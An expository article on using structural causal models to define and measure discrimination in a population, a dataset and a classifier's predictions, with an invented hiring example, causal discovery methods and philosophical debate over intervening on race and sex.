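# Defining and measuring discrimination with causal models, in a population, a dataset and a prediction

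## Structural causal models and the three levels of discrimination

Discrimination is treating some people worse than others, without justification, because of a characteristic such as sex, race or religion. A characteristic of this kind is called a protected attribute when it may not be used to decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Economists, lawyers and statisticians have measured discrimination for about fifty years, mostly by comparing how often different groups obtain a benefit. Over roughly the past decade, computer scientists have added the structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how people acquire their attributes and how others make decisions about them. An analyst can use such a model to define discrimination as the effect of group membership on people's outcomes, and then look for that effect in a whole population, in a dataset drawn from it, and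 in the predictions of a program trained on the dataset.

Suppose an employer hires 46 percent of the applicants from one ethnic group and 24 percent of those from another. Recruiters may prefer one group. They may also prefer people with degrees, which fewer members of the other group hold, or people from a region where few members of the other group live. The right remedy, and whether the employer has done anything wrong, depend on what caused the gap. If the employer then replaces its recruiters with a classifier, a program that learns from past records to sort new applicants into "hire" and "reject", will the classifier repeat the gap?

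A classifier may produce a larger gap between groups than the one in the records it was trained on. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that hired 49 percent of its female applicants and 51 percent of its male ones. If the classifier's only input is the applicant's sex, it makes the fewest mistakes by predicting the more likely outcome for each sex, so it rejects every woman and accepts every man. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100, even though the program has no bugs. Even a careful measurement of the records is therefore not enough to determine what a classifier trained on them will do.

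### The parts of a structural causal model

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) defines a structural causal model as a tuple of four parts, M = ⟨V, U, F, P(u)⟩.

- V is the set of observed variables, for example an applicant's ethnic group, education and hiring result.
- U is the set of hidden background factors: whatever affects the observed variables from outside the model, such as family circumstances or the impression an applicant leaves at an interview.
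- F contains one equation for each observed variable, of the form V_i ← f_i(pa(V_i), U_i). Here pa(V_i), the "parents" of V_i, are the observed variables that affect it directly, and U_i are the hidden factors that do so.
- P(u) is a probability distribution over the hidden factors.

The arrow in the equation shows that a structural equation is an assignment, which computes the left side from the right. An algebraic equation, by contrast, reads the same in both directions. If hiring depends on having a degree, changing whether someone has a degree can change the hiring result, but changing the hiring result does not change whether they have a degree.

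All the chance in the model sits in U. Once a person's hidden factors have definite values u, the equations fix every observed variable for that person, and so u can stand for an individual. To find how common an outcome is, one adds up the probability of all the individuals who end up with it:

P(Y = y) = Σ P(u), summed over all u for which Y(u) = y.

Every model of this kind has a causal graph, with a node for each observed variable and an arrow from each parent to its child. The graph doesn't show how large an influence is, so an arrow from degree to hiring permits an influence of any size, including none. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out a direct influence, and Plečko and Bareinboim therefore treat the missing arrows as the graph's assumptions. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that share a hidden cause. A model is Markovian if its graph has no cycles and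 its hidden factors are independent, which means the graph has no two-headed arrows.

Work on discrimination usually sorts the variables into four roles. A is the protected attribute and Y is the outcome. W stands for mediators, which A affects and which affect Y. Z stands for confounders, which affect Y and are associated with A but not caused by it. Plečko and Bareinboim call the graph with these four roles the standard fairness model. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies it to scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, with race as A, birthplace as Z, prior criminal record as W and the score as Y.

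### A hiring example

We can now model the employer from the opening question. The numbers are invented, and the equations follow the form of a university admissions example by Plečko and Bareinboim.

| Variable | Meaning | Equation (the value is 0 otherwise) |
|---|---|---|
| Z | birth region | Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5 |
| A | ethnic group: a0 (A = 0) is the disadvantaged group, a1 (A = 1) the other | A = 1 if U_A < 0.4 + 0.2Z |
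| W | university degree | W = 1 if U_W < 0.3 + 0.2A + 0.2Z |
| Y | hired | Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.05 + 0.1A + 0.1Z + 0.4W |

The four hidden factors are independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so the probability that a factor falls below a threshold equals the threshold. For instance, an applicant from group a0 and region 0 who has a degree gets the job with probability 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. The factor U_Y combines interview performance, references and luck, and low values favor the applicant. The equation for A describes only how the regions differ in composition, not an effect of birthplace on ethnicity. In region 0, 40 percent of applicants belong to a1, compared with 60 percent in region 1.

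One applicant has U_Z = 0.70, U_A = 0.55, U_W = 0.42 and U_Y = 0.30. Her U_Z is above 0.5, so she comes from region 0. The threshold for A is then 0.4, and her U_A is above it, so she belongs to group a0. The threshold for the degree is 0.3, and her U_W is above it, so she has no degree. Her hiring threshold is therefore 0.05, and her U_Y is above it, so the employer rejects her.

To find out whether an individual u would have got the job as a member of a1, we use an intervention, written do(A = 1) or, for a general value, do(a). The intervention replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves the other equations and the distribution of the hidden factors unchanged. This gives a modified model, M_a. The value of Y for u in M_a is her potential outcome, Y_a(u).

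Under do(A = 1), the same applicant still comes from region 0, because the intervention changes nothing upstream of A. Her threshold for a degree rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so with U_W = 0.42 she now has one. The hiring threshold becomes 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.55, which is above her 0.30, so the employer hires her. Her two potential outcomes are Y_0(u) = 0 and Y_1(u) = 1. In this model, her group changes the hiring decision, partly through the recruiters and partly through her education.

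For many applicants, group membership makes no difference to whether they get the job. Anyone with U_Y below 0.05 gets it in either group, and anyone with U_Y of 0.65 or more gets it in neither, since 0.65 is the highest threshold the equation can produce. Nobody in this population would lose the job by moving from a0 to a1, because every coefficient is positive.

The same device works for the whole population. P(Y = 1 | do(a)) is the share of people who would be hired if everyone's group were set to a:

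P(Y = y | do(a)) = Σ P(u), summed over all u for which Y_a(u) = y.

The share hired under do(A = a) need not equal P(Y = 1 | a), the share hired among the people who actually belong to the group. Of the applicants who belong to a1, 60 percent come from region 1. Under do(A = 1), the whole population belongs to a1, and half of it comes from region 1. The two shares differ because region affects hiring.

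An analyst with the employer's files sees only what happened. If a population of 2,000 applicants matched the model's probabilities exactly, the files would contain the following data.

| Region Z | Degree W | a0: applicants | a0: hired | a1: applicants | a1: hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 420 | 21 (5%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| 0 | yes | 180 | 81 (45%) | 200 | 110 (55%) |
| 1 | no | 200 | 30 (15%) | 180 | 45 (25%) |
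| 1 | yes | 200 | 110 (55%) | 420 | 273 (65%) |
| All | | 1,000 | 242 (24.2%) | 1,000 | 458 (45.8%) |

The hiring rates are 0.458 for a1 and 0.242 for a0, a gap of 0.216. Within each row the gap is 0.10. The rest arises because members of a1 are more often in the rows where hiring is common. How much of this remainder counts as discrimination depends on the causal measure used.

### What the gap in the records leaves open

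Most of the early work measured that overall gap. Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, describe the standard starting point, a table of two groups and two outcomes that gives the share of each group denied the benefit. The risk difference is one share minus the other. For the employer that is 0.758 − 0.542, again 0.216. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, found that the same quantity, called the "mean difference", was the most popular measure in the early machine learning literature on discrimination.

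Regulators sometimes prefer ratios. Under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a selection rate below 80 percent of the other group's rate counts as initial evidence of adverse impact. The invented employer's ratio is about 53 percent, well below that threshold. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) still describes checking a single number against a threshold as standard practice.

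In court, such a gap is enough to open a case but not to decide it, because the employer may offer a justification. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US court said the central question in employment discrimination cases is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. This counterfactual question is about potential outcomes, but a table of frequencies contains only one outcome per person.

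Researchers have tried to measure discrimination more accurately by comparing similar people, such as applicants with equal education. Romei and Ruggieri relay a warning that what remains after this adjustment is a residual, and that nobody can be sure of having included every relevant factor. The method is therefore better at showing how much of a gap the measured factors account for than at measuring discrimination.

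A second difficulty is that different processes can yield the same gap, and a risk difference cannot distinguish them. Plečko and Bareinboim's admissions example has three parameters. Being male adds α to an applicant's probability of admission, applying to a science department adds β, and the share of men who apply to science exceeds the share of women by λ. The gap between men and women is then α + λβ. With α = 0, β = 0.7 and λ = 0.2, the gap is 14 percentage points, the same as Plečko and Bareinboim compute from the Berkeley admissions data, and the admissions officers pay no attention to sex. With α = 0.14 and λ = 0, the gap is again 14 points, but it arises entirely because the officers favour men.

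Looking at the departments would help here, because the records differ once department is in the table, but sometimes even that fails. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) point out that several causal structures can usually produce the same joint distribution of the observed variables. They prove that no criterion computed from that distribution alone can in general determine whether a protected attribute influences a prediction along a path that people would consider unacceptable. Their proof uses distributions that happen to lack some dependence the graph would lead one to expect, and they argue that such distributions arise naturally when people design predictors. An analyst who wants to know what produced a gap therefore has to make assumptions about the mechanism, and a structural causal model is a way of writing them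 down so that others can inspect them.

### Population, dataset and prediction

In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2017), Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu, computer scientists at the University of Arkansas, used causal graphs to find discrimination in historical data and remove it before anyone trained a classifier on the data. Zhang and Wu (2017) explained in *Anti-discrimination learning* that the causal approach is needed because proof of discrimination requires a causal relationship, not just an association. Methods that clean the data before training, known as preprocessing methods, assumed that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data would make discrimination-free predictions. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) later observed in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* that no theory supported this assumption or indicated how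 much discrimination the predictions might contain.

To examine it, they needed a definition of discrimination that applied to both the data and the predictions. Žliobaitė had already noted that one can measure discrimination on historical data, on predictions or on models. Zhang and colleagues added a single causal model underlying all three. Their framework has four objects.

The population M is the structural causal model of the real process, including the equation that describes how human decision makers arrive at Y. Nobody observes M directly. The dataset D consists of n records (a, z, w, y) drawn from M, such as the employer's files. A learning algorithm uses D to produce a classifier h, which maps an applicant's observed attributes to a prediction Ŷ = h(a, z, w).

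Once the employer starts using h, new applicants still come from the same population. Their birth regions, ethnic groups and degrees arise as before, and the only difference is that h now determines the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the equation for the decision in M with h and call the result M_h, the causal model of prediction. Replacing each decision in the old records with h's prediction gives a relabelled dataset, D_h, which they treat as a sample from M_h.

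For the invented employer, let h hire exactly those applicants whose hiring probability under the equation for Y is at least one half. The earlier applicant, who has no degree and belongs to a0, has a probability of 0.05, so h rejects her. Under do(A = 1) she has a degree and her probability is 0.55, so h hires her. Her U_Y of 0.30 no longer affects the decision, because h treats all applicants with the same recorded attributes identically. Among people from region 0 with a degree, recruiters hired 45 percent of those in a0 and 55 percent of those in a1, whereas h rejects everyone in a0 and hires everyone in a1.

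It remains to say what one measures in each of the four places. For an individual u, the difference that group membership makes is Y_a1(u) − Y_a0(u), where the subscripts a1 and a0 stand for do(A = 1) and do(A = 0). Zhang and colleagues average this difference over the population and call the result the discriminatory effect, DE:

DE_M = E[Y_a1(u) − Y_a0(u)] = P(Y = 1 | do(a1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(a0)).

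The same formula with Ŷ in place of Y gives DE_Mh.

| Quantity | Whose decisions | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE_M | the human decision makers', in the population | the average effect of A on the actual outcome Y | true value, unknown |
| DE_D | the human decision makers', in the n records of D | DE_M, as far as the records reveal it | estimate of DE_M |
| DE_Mh | the classifier's, in the population | the average effect of A on the prediction Ŷ | true value for the given h, unknown |
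| DE_Dh | the classifier's, on the same n records | DE_Mh, as far as the relabelled records reveal it | estimate of DE_Mh |

The three levels produce four quantities because discrimination in prediction has both a true value and an estimate. An employer accountable for its classifier needs to know DE_Mh, which concerns future applicants, but it can compute only DE_D and DE_Dh from its files. Two kinds of error can separate these estimates from DE_Mh. Each estimate can differ from its true value because a finite sample may be unrepresentative, and DE_Dh can differ from DE_D because the classifier's mistakes may fall unevenly on the groups. Zhang and colleagues combine the two errors in a probabilistic bound on DE_Mh.

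The four-part scheme does not depend on this particular measure. The conference version, *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (2018), allows DE to be any reasonable causal measure, then narrows the analysis with three assumptions: the model is Markovian; every effect of A on the outcome counts as discriminatory, including one that runs through education; and no observed variable affects A, nor does the outcome affect any other observed variable. Under these assumptions, DE_M equals the ordinary risk difference, which the paper says helps explain when the risk difference is appropriate. The invented employer does not meet these assumptions because its applicants' ethnic group is associated with their birth region. The observed 0.216 therefore combines the effect of A with an association due to region.

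Zhang and colleagues also computed all four quantities in an experiment. The true values are normally unknown, so they built a population in which they could calculate them. They took the Adult dataset, a standard collection of records on people's education, occupation and income, and reduced each of its 11 attributes to two values. They then fitted a causal model to the data and treated the model as the truth. Sex was the protected attribute, income was the outcome, and DE_M was 0.130. They drew 100 datasets at each of three sizes from this population. They trained two classifiers on each dataset, a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and a support vector machine, which classifies by a boundary between the two classes.

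| Average over 100 datasets | 500 records | 2,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE_D | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| DE_Dh, decision tree | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.138 |
| DE_Mh, decision tree | 0.139 | 0.130 | 0.138 |
| DE_Dh, support vector machine | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.150 |
| DE_Mh, support vector machine | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.150 |

Averaged over a hundred datasets, DE_D is close to the true value at every size, but an employer has only one dataset. The variances that Zhang and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.04 at 500 records, so a single sample of that size could easily give an estimate of 0.09 or 0.17. At 10,000 records, the standard deviation falls to about 0.009.

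The extra data helped the support vector machine much less. At 10,000 records, the standard deviation of its true effect, DE_Mh, across training sets was still about 0.066. Sampling error in the measurement cannot explain this variation, because DE_Mh is computed from the known population. The classifiers actually differed in how much they discriminated, although they had all learned from the same population.

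## Writing down the causal model, and what it means to change someone's race or sex

Zhang and colleagues could calculate the true discriminatory effect because they had chosen the population's equations. An employer has only its files and what people know about how applicants get their degrees, addresses and jobs. It has to turn this knowledge into a causal graph before it can calculate any effect, and the graph determines which part of the hiring gap counts as an effect of group membership.

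### Specifying the model

The work can proceed in six steps.

1. Fix the decision and the population. The invented employer decides whom to hire among the people who applied. If the population were everyone of working age nearby, the choice to apply would belong to the mechanism too.
2. Code the protected attribute. The employer can use the group that applicants declare, the group that recruiters perceive or an entry in an official register, and these may disagree about the same person.
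3. List the variables: whatever the decision makers took into account, and whatever else might explain why the groups fare differently, whether or not the files contain it.
4. Sort the variables into mediators and confounders by asking of each one whether A may have affected it.
5. Draw the arrows. No arrow may run backward in time. Where time order permits an arrow, leave it out only if there is good reason to believe that the first variable has no direct influence on the second.
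6. For every pair, ask whether something outside the list could affect both. If so, join the two with a two-headed arrow.

How a study codes the attribute can help decide a court case. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a lawsuit in which the US Department of Justice accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Hispanic drivers. The department's expert had hired two observers to sit in parked cars, count traffic violations and note which drivers looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the study because the observers had followed no stated standard for who counted as Hispanic, and the department lost in 2015.

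For the invented employer, the four variables form six pairs. Region and group come before the degree, and the degree comes before the hiring decision, so the analyst draws an arrow forward in time for five of the pairs. In the sixth pair, region and group, neither causes the other. They are correlated because of where the applicants' ancestors settled, which the files do not record, so the analyst joins them with a two-headed arrow.

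The last step takes more imagination. Rich parents might help their child get a degree and also find a job through family friends. The invented equations rule this out because their hidden factors are independent of one another. But an analyst who had only the files would have to consider adding a two-headed arrow between W and Y.

### A full graph, four groups, or an algorithm

Experts can draw the full graph, which means deciding how every pair of variables is related. Plečko and Bareinboim do this for COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend. Their graph has seven variables (race, sex, age, juvenile offenses, prior offenses, the degree of the charge, and the prediction), which make 21 pairs. Fifteen variables would make 105, and few experts have a well-founded opinion on every pair.

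The standard fairness model requires much less. For COMPAS, the analyst puts sex and age into Z and the two offense counts and the charge into W, then asks only whether hidden factors connect one group of variables with another. Relations within Z and within W can be anything, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether juvenile offenses affect the later charge or whether some hidden factor affects both.

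The four-group graph gives too little information when an analyst wants to accept differences due to one mediator but not another, such as experience but not education. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs the whole analysis once the user has sorted the variables into the four groups. The paper's formulas for dividing an indirect effect among several mediators require the causal order of those mediators, which the graph does not supply.

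The model also makes some strong assumptions: neither A nor the mediators affect Z, the outcome affects nothing, and hidden factors may connect A with Z but no other pair of groups. Analysts cannot use the data to test these assumptions or to detect a variable placed in the wrong group, because the graph connects every pair of groups and so implies no independence that the data could contradict. Any joint distribution of A, Z, W and Y fits the standard fairness model.

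The remaining option is to learn the graph from the data. The two best-known algorithms for this are PC (named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour) and FCI ("fast causal inference").

PC starts by drawing a line between every pair of variables. It tests whether each pair is independent, first in all records, then among records that agree on one neighboring variable, then among records that agree on two, and so on. When it finds that a pair is independent, it deletes the line between them and stores the variables it held fixed. It then adds arrowheads. Suppose X and Y each have a line to M but none to each other. If PC found X and Y independent without holding M fixed, M must be a common effect of both, because any other arrangement would have left them associated. PC then points both arrows at M. Finally, it directs any remaining line whose opposite direction would create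 a cycle or a common effect that the tests had ruled out.

This procedure doesn't narrow down the causal graph for the invented employer. Every pair among the four variables stays associated whichever of the others are held fixed, so PC deletes no line and places no arrowhead. Its output covers 24 graphs, one for each order in which the four variables could cause one another, including some in which getting the job determines the applicant's ethnic group. The time order, which the analyst has to add, settles everything except how region and group are related.

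PC can direct more of the lines when some variables are independent. If region and group were independent, PC would delete the line between them and show that both point to the degree and to the hiring decision. It still could not direct the line between degree and hiring, because the graph implies the same independences whichever way that line points. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and PC can return only the class.

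PC assumes that no hidden factor affects two of the listed variables, which is hard to believe for data about discrimination. FCI drops this assumption, but its output leaves more graphs possible. It begins with the same deletions, then runs additional tests that hold more distant variables fixed, because holding nearby ones fixed may not be enough when there are hidden causes. Besides arrowheads and plain ends, its output can contain circles. In the variant with independent region and group, FCI would put an arrowhead at the degree and a circle at the region. The arrowhead means that the degree does not affect the region. The circle leaves open whether the region affects the degree or a hidden factor affects both.

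Both algorithms also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, and never because two influences happen to cancel. The distributions that Kilbertus and colleagues used in their proof violate this condition. Both algorithms also rely on a long series of statistical tests, some of which will give wrong results in a finite sample, and one wrongly deleted line can cause several others to point the wrong way.

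Other algorithms make different assumptions, for example about the form of the equations, and can return different graphs from the same records. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) ran three procedures on the Adult data and found that paths relevant to fairness were present, absent or undecided depending on the procedure. For discrimination data, it seems wiser to use an algorithm to check whether an expert was right to leave out certain arrows than to use it to draw the graph.

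### Common errors

The most serious mistake is to treat a mediator as a confounder. In the hiring example, setting everyone's group to a1 instead of a0 raises the hiring rate from 0.26 to 0.44, so the total effect is 0.18. If the analyst includes the degree in Z, the analysis compares only applicants with the same region and education, and finds a difference of 0.10. It wrongly counts the 0.08 that group membership contributes through education as a spurious association instead of as part of the effect of A.

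Something like this may have happened in two of Berarducci and colleagues' worked examples, which use the Adult data with sex as the protected attribute. The first treats education as a confounder, although a person's sex precedes their education. In the second, the confounders are native country and "relationship", a person's position in the household. Women in these data are 17.4 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. With these confounders, the total effect of sex is half a percentage point and 97 percent of the gap counts as spurious, so Berarducci and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial discrimination.

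But the values of "relationship" include "husband" and "wife", which almost always indicate a person's sex. A person's place in a household is also at least partly a result of their sex, not a cause of it. Much of what the analysis classifies as spurious may therefore be an effect of sex.

Another error is to omit a proxy, a variable from which decision makers can infer the protected attribute, such as a name, an accent or a postcode. If the employer's recruiters prefer certain postcodes and the graph omits postcode, the arrow from A to Y includes the effect of that preference, and the employer looks for ethnic prejudice when it should look at a rule about addresses. With a classifier, the omission can instead hide the protected attribute's influence. An analyst who knows that the classifier never receives the ethnic group may draw no arrow from A to Ŷ. If the graph also omits the postcode,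 which the classifier does receive, the analysis misses the influence that runs through it. For such reasons, Kilbertus and colleagues recommend giving the protected attribute and its proxies separate nodes.

Whether a variable is a harmless mediator or a suspicious proxy is often a matter of judgment. Zanna and colleagues point out that one account may treat education as a legitimate mediator while another treats it as a stand-in for accumulated disadvantage. They propose that analysts record such choices on a form called a "Causal Card" and attach it to the result, so that a judge or manager who reads "no effect" can see which choices the finding depends on.

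Analysts also tend to assume, without much thought, that nothing causes the protected attribute or is associated with it. This is often reasonable for sex, since sex at birth is close to random. It is less reasonable for ethnic group, which children inherit together with their parents' region, wealth and language. If the invented employer ignored region, it would report the full 0.216 as the effect of group membership instead of 0.18. Even for sex, the assumption can fail among applicants, because men and women may differ in how they decide whether to apply.

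### The objection that race and sex are not separable causes

All these steps assume that the intervention do(a) is meaningful. The intervention replaces the equation for A and leaves every other equation unchanged. This is easy to picture when A is whether someone has a degree, but several philosophers and legal scholars doubt that an intervention on race or sex is meaningful.

An experiment that changes someone's race may be impossible in practice, but the bigger problem is deciding what it would change. Weinberger (2023) remarks in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that everyone understands what an experiment forcing people to smoke would be, even though no ethics board would allow it. With race, one could alter a fetus's genes, an adult's appearance or an employer's belief, and each would have different effects. A candidate who was turned down for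 a job last week is presumably not asking whether she would have got it after a whole life as a member of another race, since in that life she might never have applied.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, go further and object to the arrows that leave the protected attribute. A structural causal model is modular: each equation represents a separate mechanism, which can be changed without disturbing the rest. Modularity lets an analyst block one path from sex to admission and leave another open. In the usual graph of the Berkeley admissions data, sex affects the choice of department, and both affect admission. If this graph is right, one could remove the tendency of men to apply to mathematics more often than women do without changing what sex is or how it directly affects admission.

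Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this, using religion as an example. Suppose an analyst draws arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility, belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass. By modularity, one could send all Catholics to synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing Catholicism or its other effects. That is absurd, because the Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. The relation is constitutive, not causal. A cause comes before its effect and exists independently of it, whereas the parts of a thing make it what it is at the same moment. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it, and if one takes away a hydrogen atom, what remains is no longer water.

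They think sex and race resemble Catholicism in this respect. Part of being a man or a woman in our society is that people associate mathematics with men and that men apply to study it more often. An arrow from sex to department choice then misdescribes part of what sex is as an effect of sex. In the employer's graph, the doubtful arrow runs from A to W. If having worse access to universities is part of belonging to a0, the equation for the degree does not describe an effect of membership.

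An admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them behaves irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but hardly anyone would call this discrimination in the sense that matters for race or sex. It would be discrimination in a society that steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and into certain careers, and gave them lower social status. So what makes a "direct effect of sex" morally wrong depends on the social patterns that the graph separates out as indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little justification for separating the two.

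Their argument holds only for features that constitute a category. They say such features are not modular, but they give no test for identifying them. They also accept that one can change a feature of a single person, since it is easy to imagine a Catholic who skips Mass. The problem arises when the category as a whole changes. This distinction reveals an ambiguity in the total effect. Taken literally, P(Y = 1 | do(a1)) describes a population in which everyone belongs to a1. Such a society would have no ethnic division, and there would be no reason to expect its recruiters to follow the old equation for Y. The formula is defensible only as an average over changes to one applicant at a time, in a society that otherwise stays the same.

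Kohler-Hausmann had earlier applied similar reasoning to the legal test for discrimination, which is whether an otherwise identical person of another race would have fared better. She argues that the signs of race shape how people interpret everything else about a person. So two résumés that differ only in the name are not otherwise identical, because the reader sees the same university or employment gap differently. She considers discrimination to be what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept, one used to describe and condemn at once. Applying it requires an account of what the racial category consists of and a moral theory of how people in that category ought to be treated, neither of which a causal effect provides.

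She writes that audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications, can provide evidence of discrimination because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. But she disputes the claim that such studies isolate the effect of race. If she is right, a measured gap of 0.10 may still be accurate, but it does not by itself establish discrimination.

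### Changing the signal, the parts or the level of description

One answer to these critics, proposed by Greiner and Rubin (2011), is to intervene on the race the decision maker perceives instead of on race itself. The standard example is an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks.

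Weinberger adds that such an experiment is informative only if the name is a reliable signal of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from birth certificates and then surveyed people about them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way. Weinberger calls the experimental procedure signal manipulation, meaning that the experimenter changes the signal to the value it would have had if the person had belonged to the other group.

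The same idea applies to studies in which nobody alters a signal. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared police stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. If the racial disparity is larger by day, the visible signal probably caused the difference.

For the invented employer, signal manipulation recovers the direct effect. Applications that differ only in the signal of group membership would show a gap of 0.10, whatever region and degree they contain. With a classifier the intervention is even simpler and needs no theory of what ethnicity is, since one can edit the group entry that the program reads. The classifier from the previous section hires 200 of the 1,000 applicants from a0. Changing only the group entry in their files to a1 raises that number to 380.

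The indirect effect is harder to test by experiment. It equals 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, where 0.2 is the increase in the chance of a degree that comes with membership in a1, and 0.4 is the increase in the chance of a job that comes with a degree. The employer can check the 0.4 with applications that differ in education. Checking the 0.2 would require changing how teachers, neighbors and admissions officers had treated the applicant over some twenty years. As Weinberger notes, the current recruiter's perception of a candidate does not explain her present qualifications. He therefore keeps race in the graph as a status distinct from its signals. He compares it to the authenticity of a painting, because society decides that authenticity matters, yet a painting can be authentic even if it is mislabeled.

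Critics reply that perception is no simpler than race. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that the predominant view in causal inference defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equates it with disparate treatment in law. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that this substitution doesn't remove the problem, because if names and schools help to constitute race, they also help to constitute the perception of it. They cite Hu's evidence that a name alone can change how readers interpret an applicant's university, hometown and work experience. This is less of a problem for measuring a direct effect, since the altered name still produces the difference in callbacks, even if it does so partly by making the recruiter think less of the same university.

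Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements such as names, some of which an experimenter can change. This account fits the view that race is socially constructed, and it defines an effect for each element that can be changed. It does not define an effect of race as a whole unless someone explains how the elements combine. Weinberger also objects that it cannot explain why experimenters choose names so carefully. They do so because a name carries information about race, which he thinks makes it a proxy for race rather than a part of it.

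Mossé and colleagues supply the missing rule for adding up, and they drop the assumption that race and its parts must appear in the same graph. In their example, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. It is true that the bird pecked because the object was crimson, and also true that it pecked because the object was red. A single causal graph cannot contain both variables, because nobody can turn a red object blue and leave it crimson.

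One causal graph can contain shades and another can contain colors. A function called an alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The graph of colors is an abstraction of the graph of shades if intervening on the shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the color. This condition is called causal consistency. Race is a coarse variable, like color, and ancestry, appearance, name and schooling are among the fine variables, like shades. Changing someone's race in the model means changing enough of the fine variables to move the person from one racial category to another. Modularity has to hold within each graph but not between them, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection no longer rules out the model.

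The hiring example shows that causal consistency is a demanding condition if education is part of what makes up group membership. An applicant from region 0 who belongs to a0 and has no degree gets the job with probability 0.05. As a member of a1, she would get it with probability 0.15 without a degree and 0.55 with one. Moving her to a1 therefore has no single effect, because it adds either 0.10 or 0.50 depending on whether she then has a degree. Mossé and colleagues accept approximate consistency if the average effect is close to nearly all the individual effects, but this example doesn't meet that condition either.

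An analyst can still compare typical members. Half of the a1 applicants from region 0 have degrees, so their average hiring probability is 0.35, against 0.17 for a0 applicants. The difference is 0.18 in both regions. This equals the total effect, but no part of it is indirect any more, because education is now part of the group variable instead of a step between the group and the job. Abstraction can therefore preserve direct and total effects, given an alignment that people accept. But there is an effect through education only if the analyst keeps education out of the definition of the group.

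The framework also does not determine which fine variables an experimenter should change. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an employer who fires a man for being gay discriminates by sex, because it would not have fired a woman attracted to men. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but they disagreed about what else should change with it. Mossé and colleagues hold that such choices are partly normative. They make the same point about changing only the name on a résumé from "Greg" to "Jamal". The new résumé may describe very few real people, so the comparison is relevant only if one can argue that those people deserve equal treatment.

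They also allow for the question the critics prefer. Besides changing a person's race within the existing social order, one can change the alignment itself and ask how she would have fared if race had been constituted differently. Mossé and colleagues call the resulting notion norm discrimination and regard it as causal too. It is much harder to measure because it concerns a society with different rules for classifying people. An audit changes one application and leaves society as it is, and the employer's files contain no applicants from that other society.

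## Choosing a causal measure of discrimination

The employer, its lawyers and its critics can all accept the same graph and equations and still disagree about how much discrimination there is. The recruiters' own preference for a1 contributes 0.10, the total effect of group membership is 0.18, and the gap in the files is 0.216. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things, so an analyst has to choose what to measure before estimating anything.

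For each measure, a positive number means that a1 does better. Published formulas often have different signs. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) uses x1 for the disadvantaged group, and several papers define the indirect and spurious effects with the groups swapped and then subtract those effects.

### The total effect

TE = P(Y_a1 = 1) − P(Y_a0 = 1)

Zhang and colleagues call the average difference that group membership makes the "discriminatory effect", and it is 0.18 for the employer. They built their theory on this measure because they considered it the easiest causal relationship to interpret and estimate.

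The path through education accounts for 0.08 of the 0.18. Someone who thinks a0 applicants should not be disadvantaged by worse schooling will want to include this part, but the employer may answer that it doesn't run the schools.

The total effect also leaves out differences that are associated with group membership but not caused by it. Zhang and Bareinboim describe a company that hires only well-educated people, in a society where educated people rarely practice a religion. In their simulation of 5,000 applicants, the company hired every nonbeliever and no believer, yet the total effect of religion was −0.014, which is zero up to sampling error. Zero is arguably the right answer, since the company may insist on education. But a judge who knows only the hiring gap and the total effect cannot tell what produced the gap.

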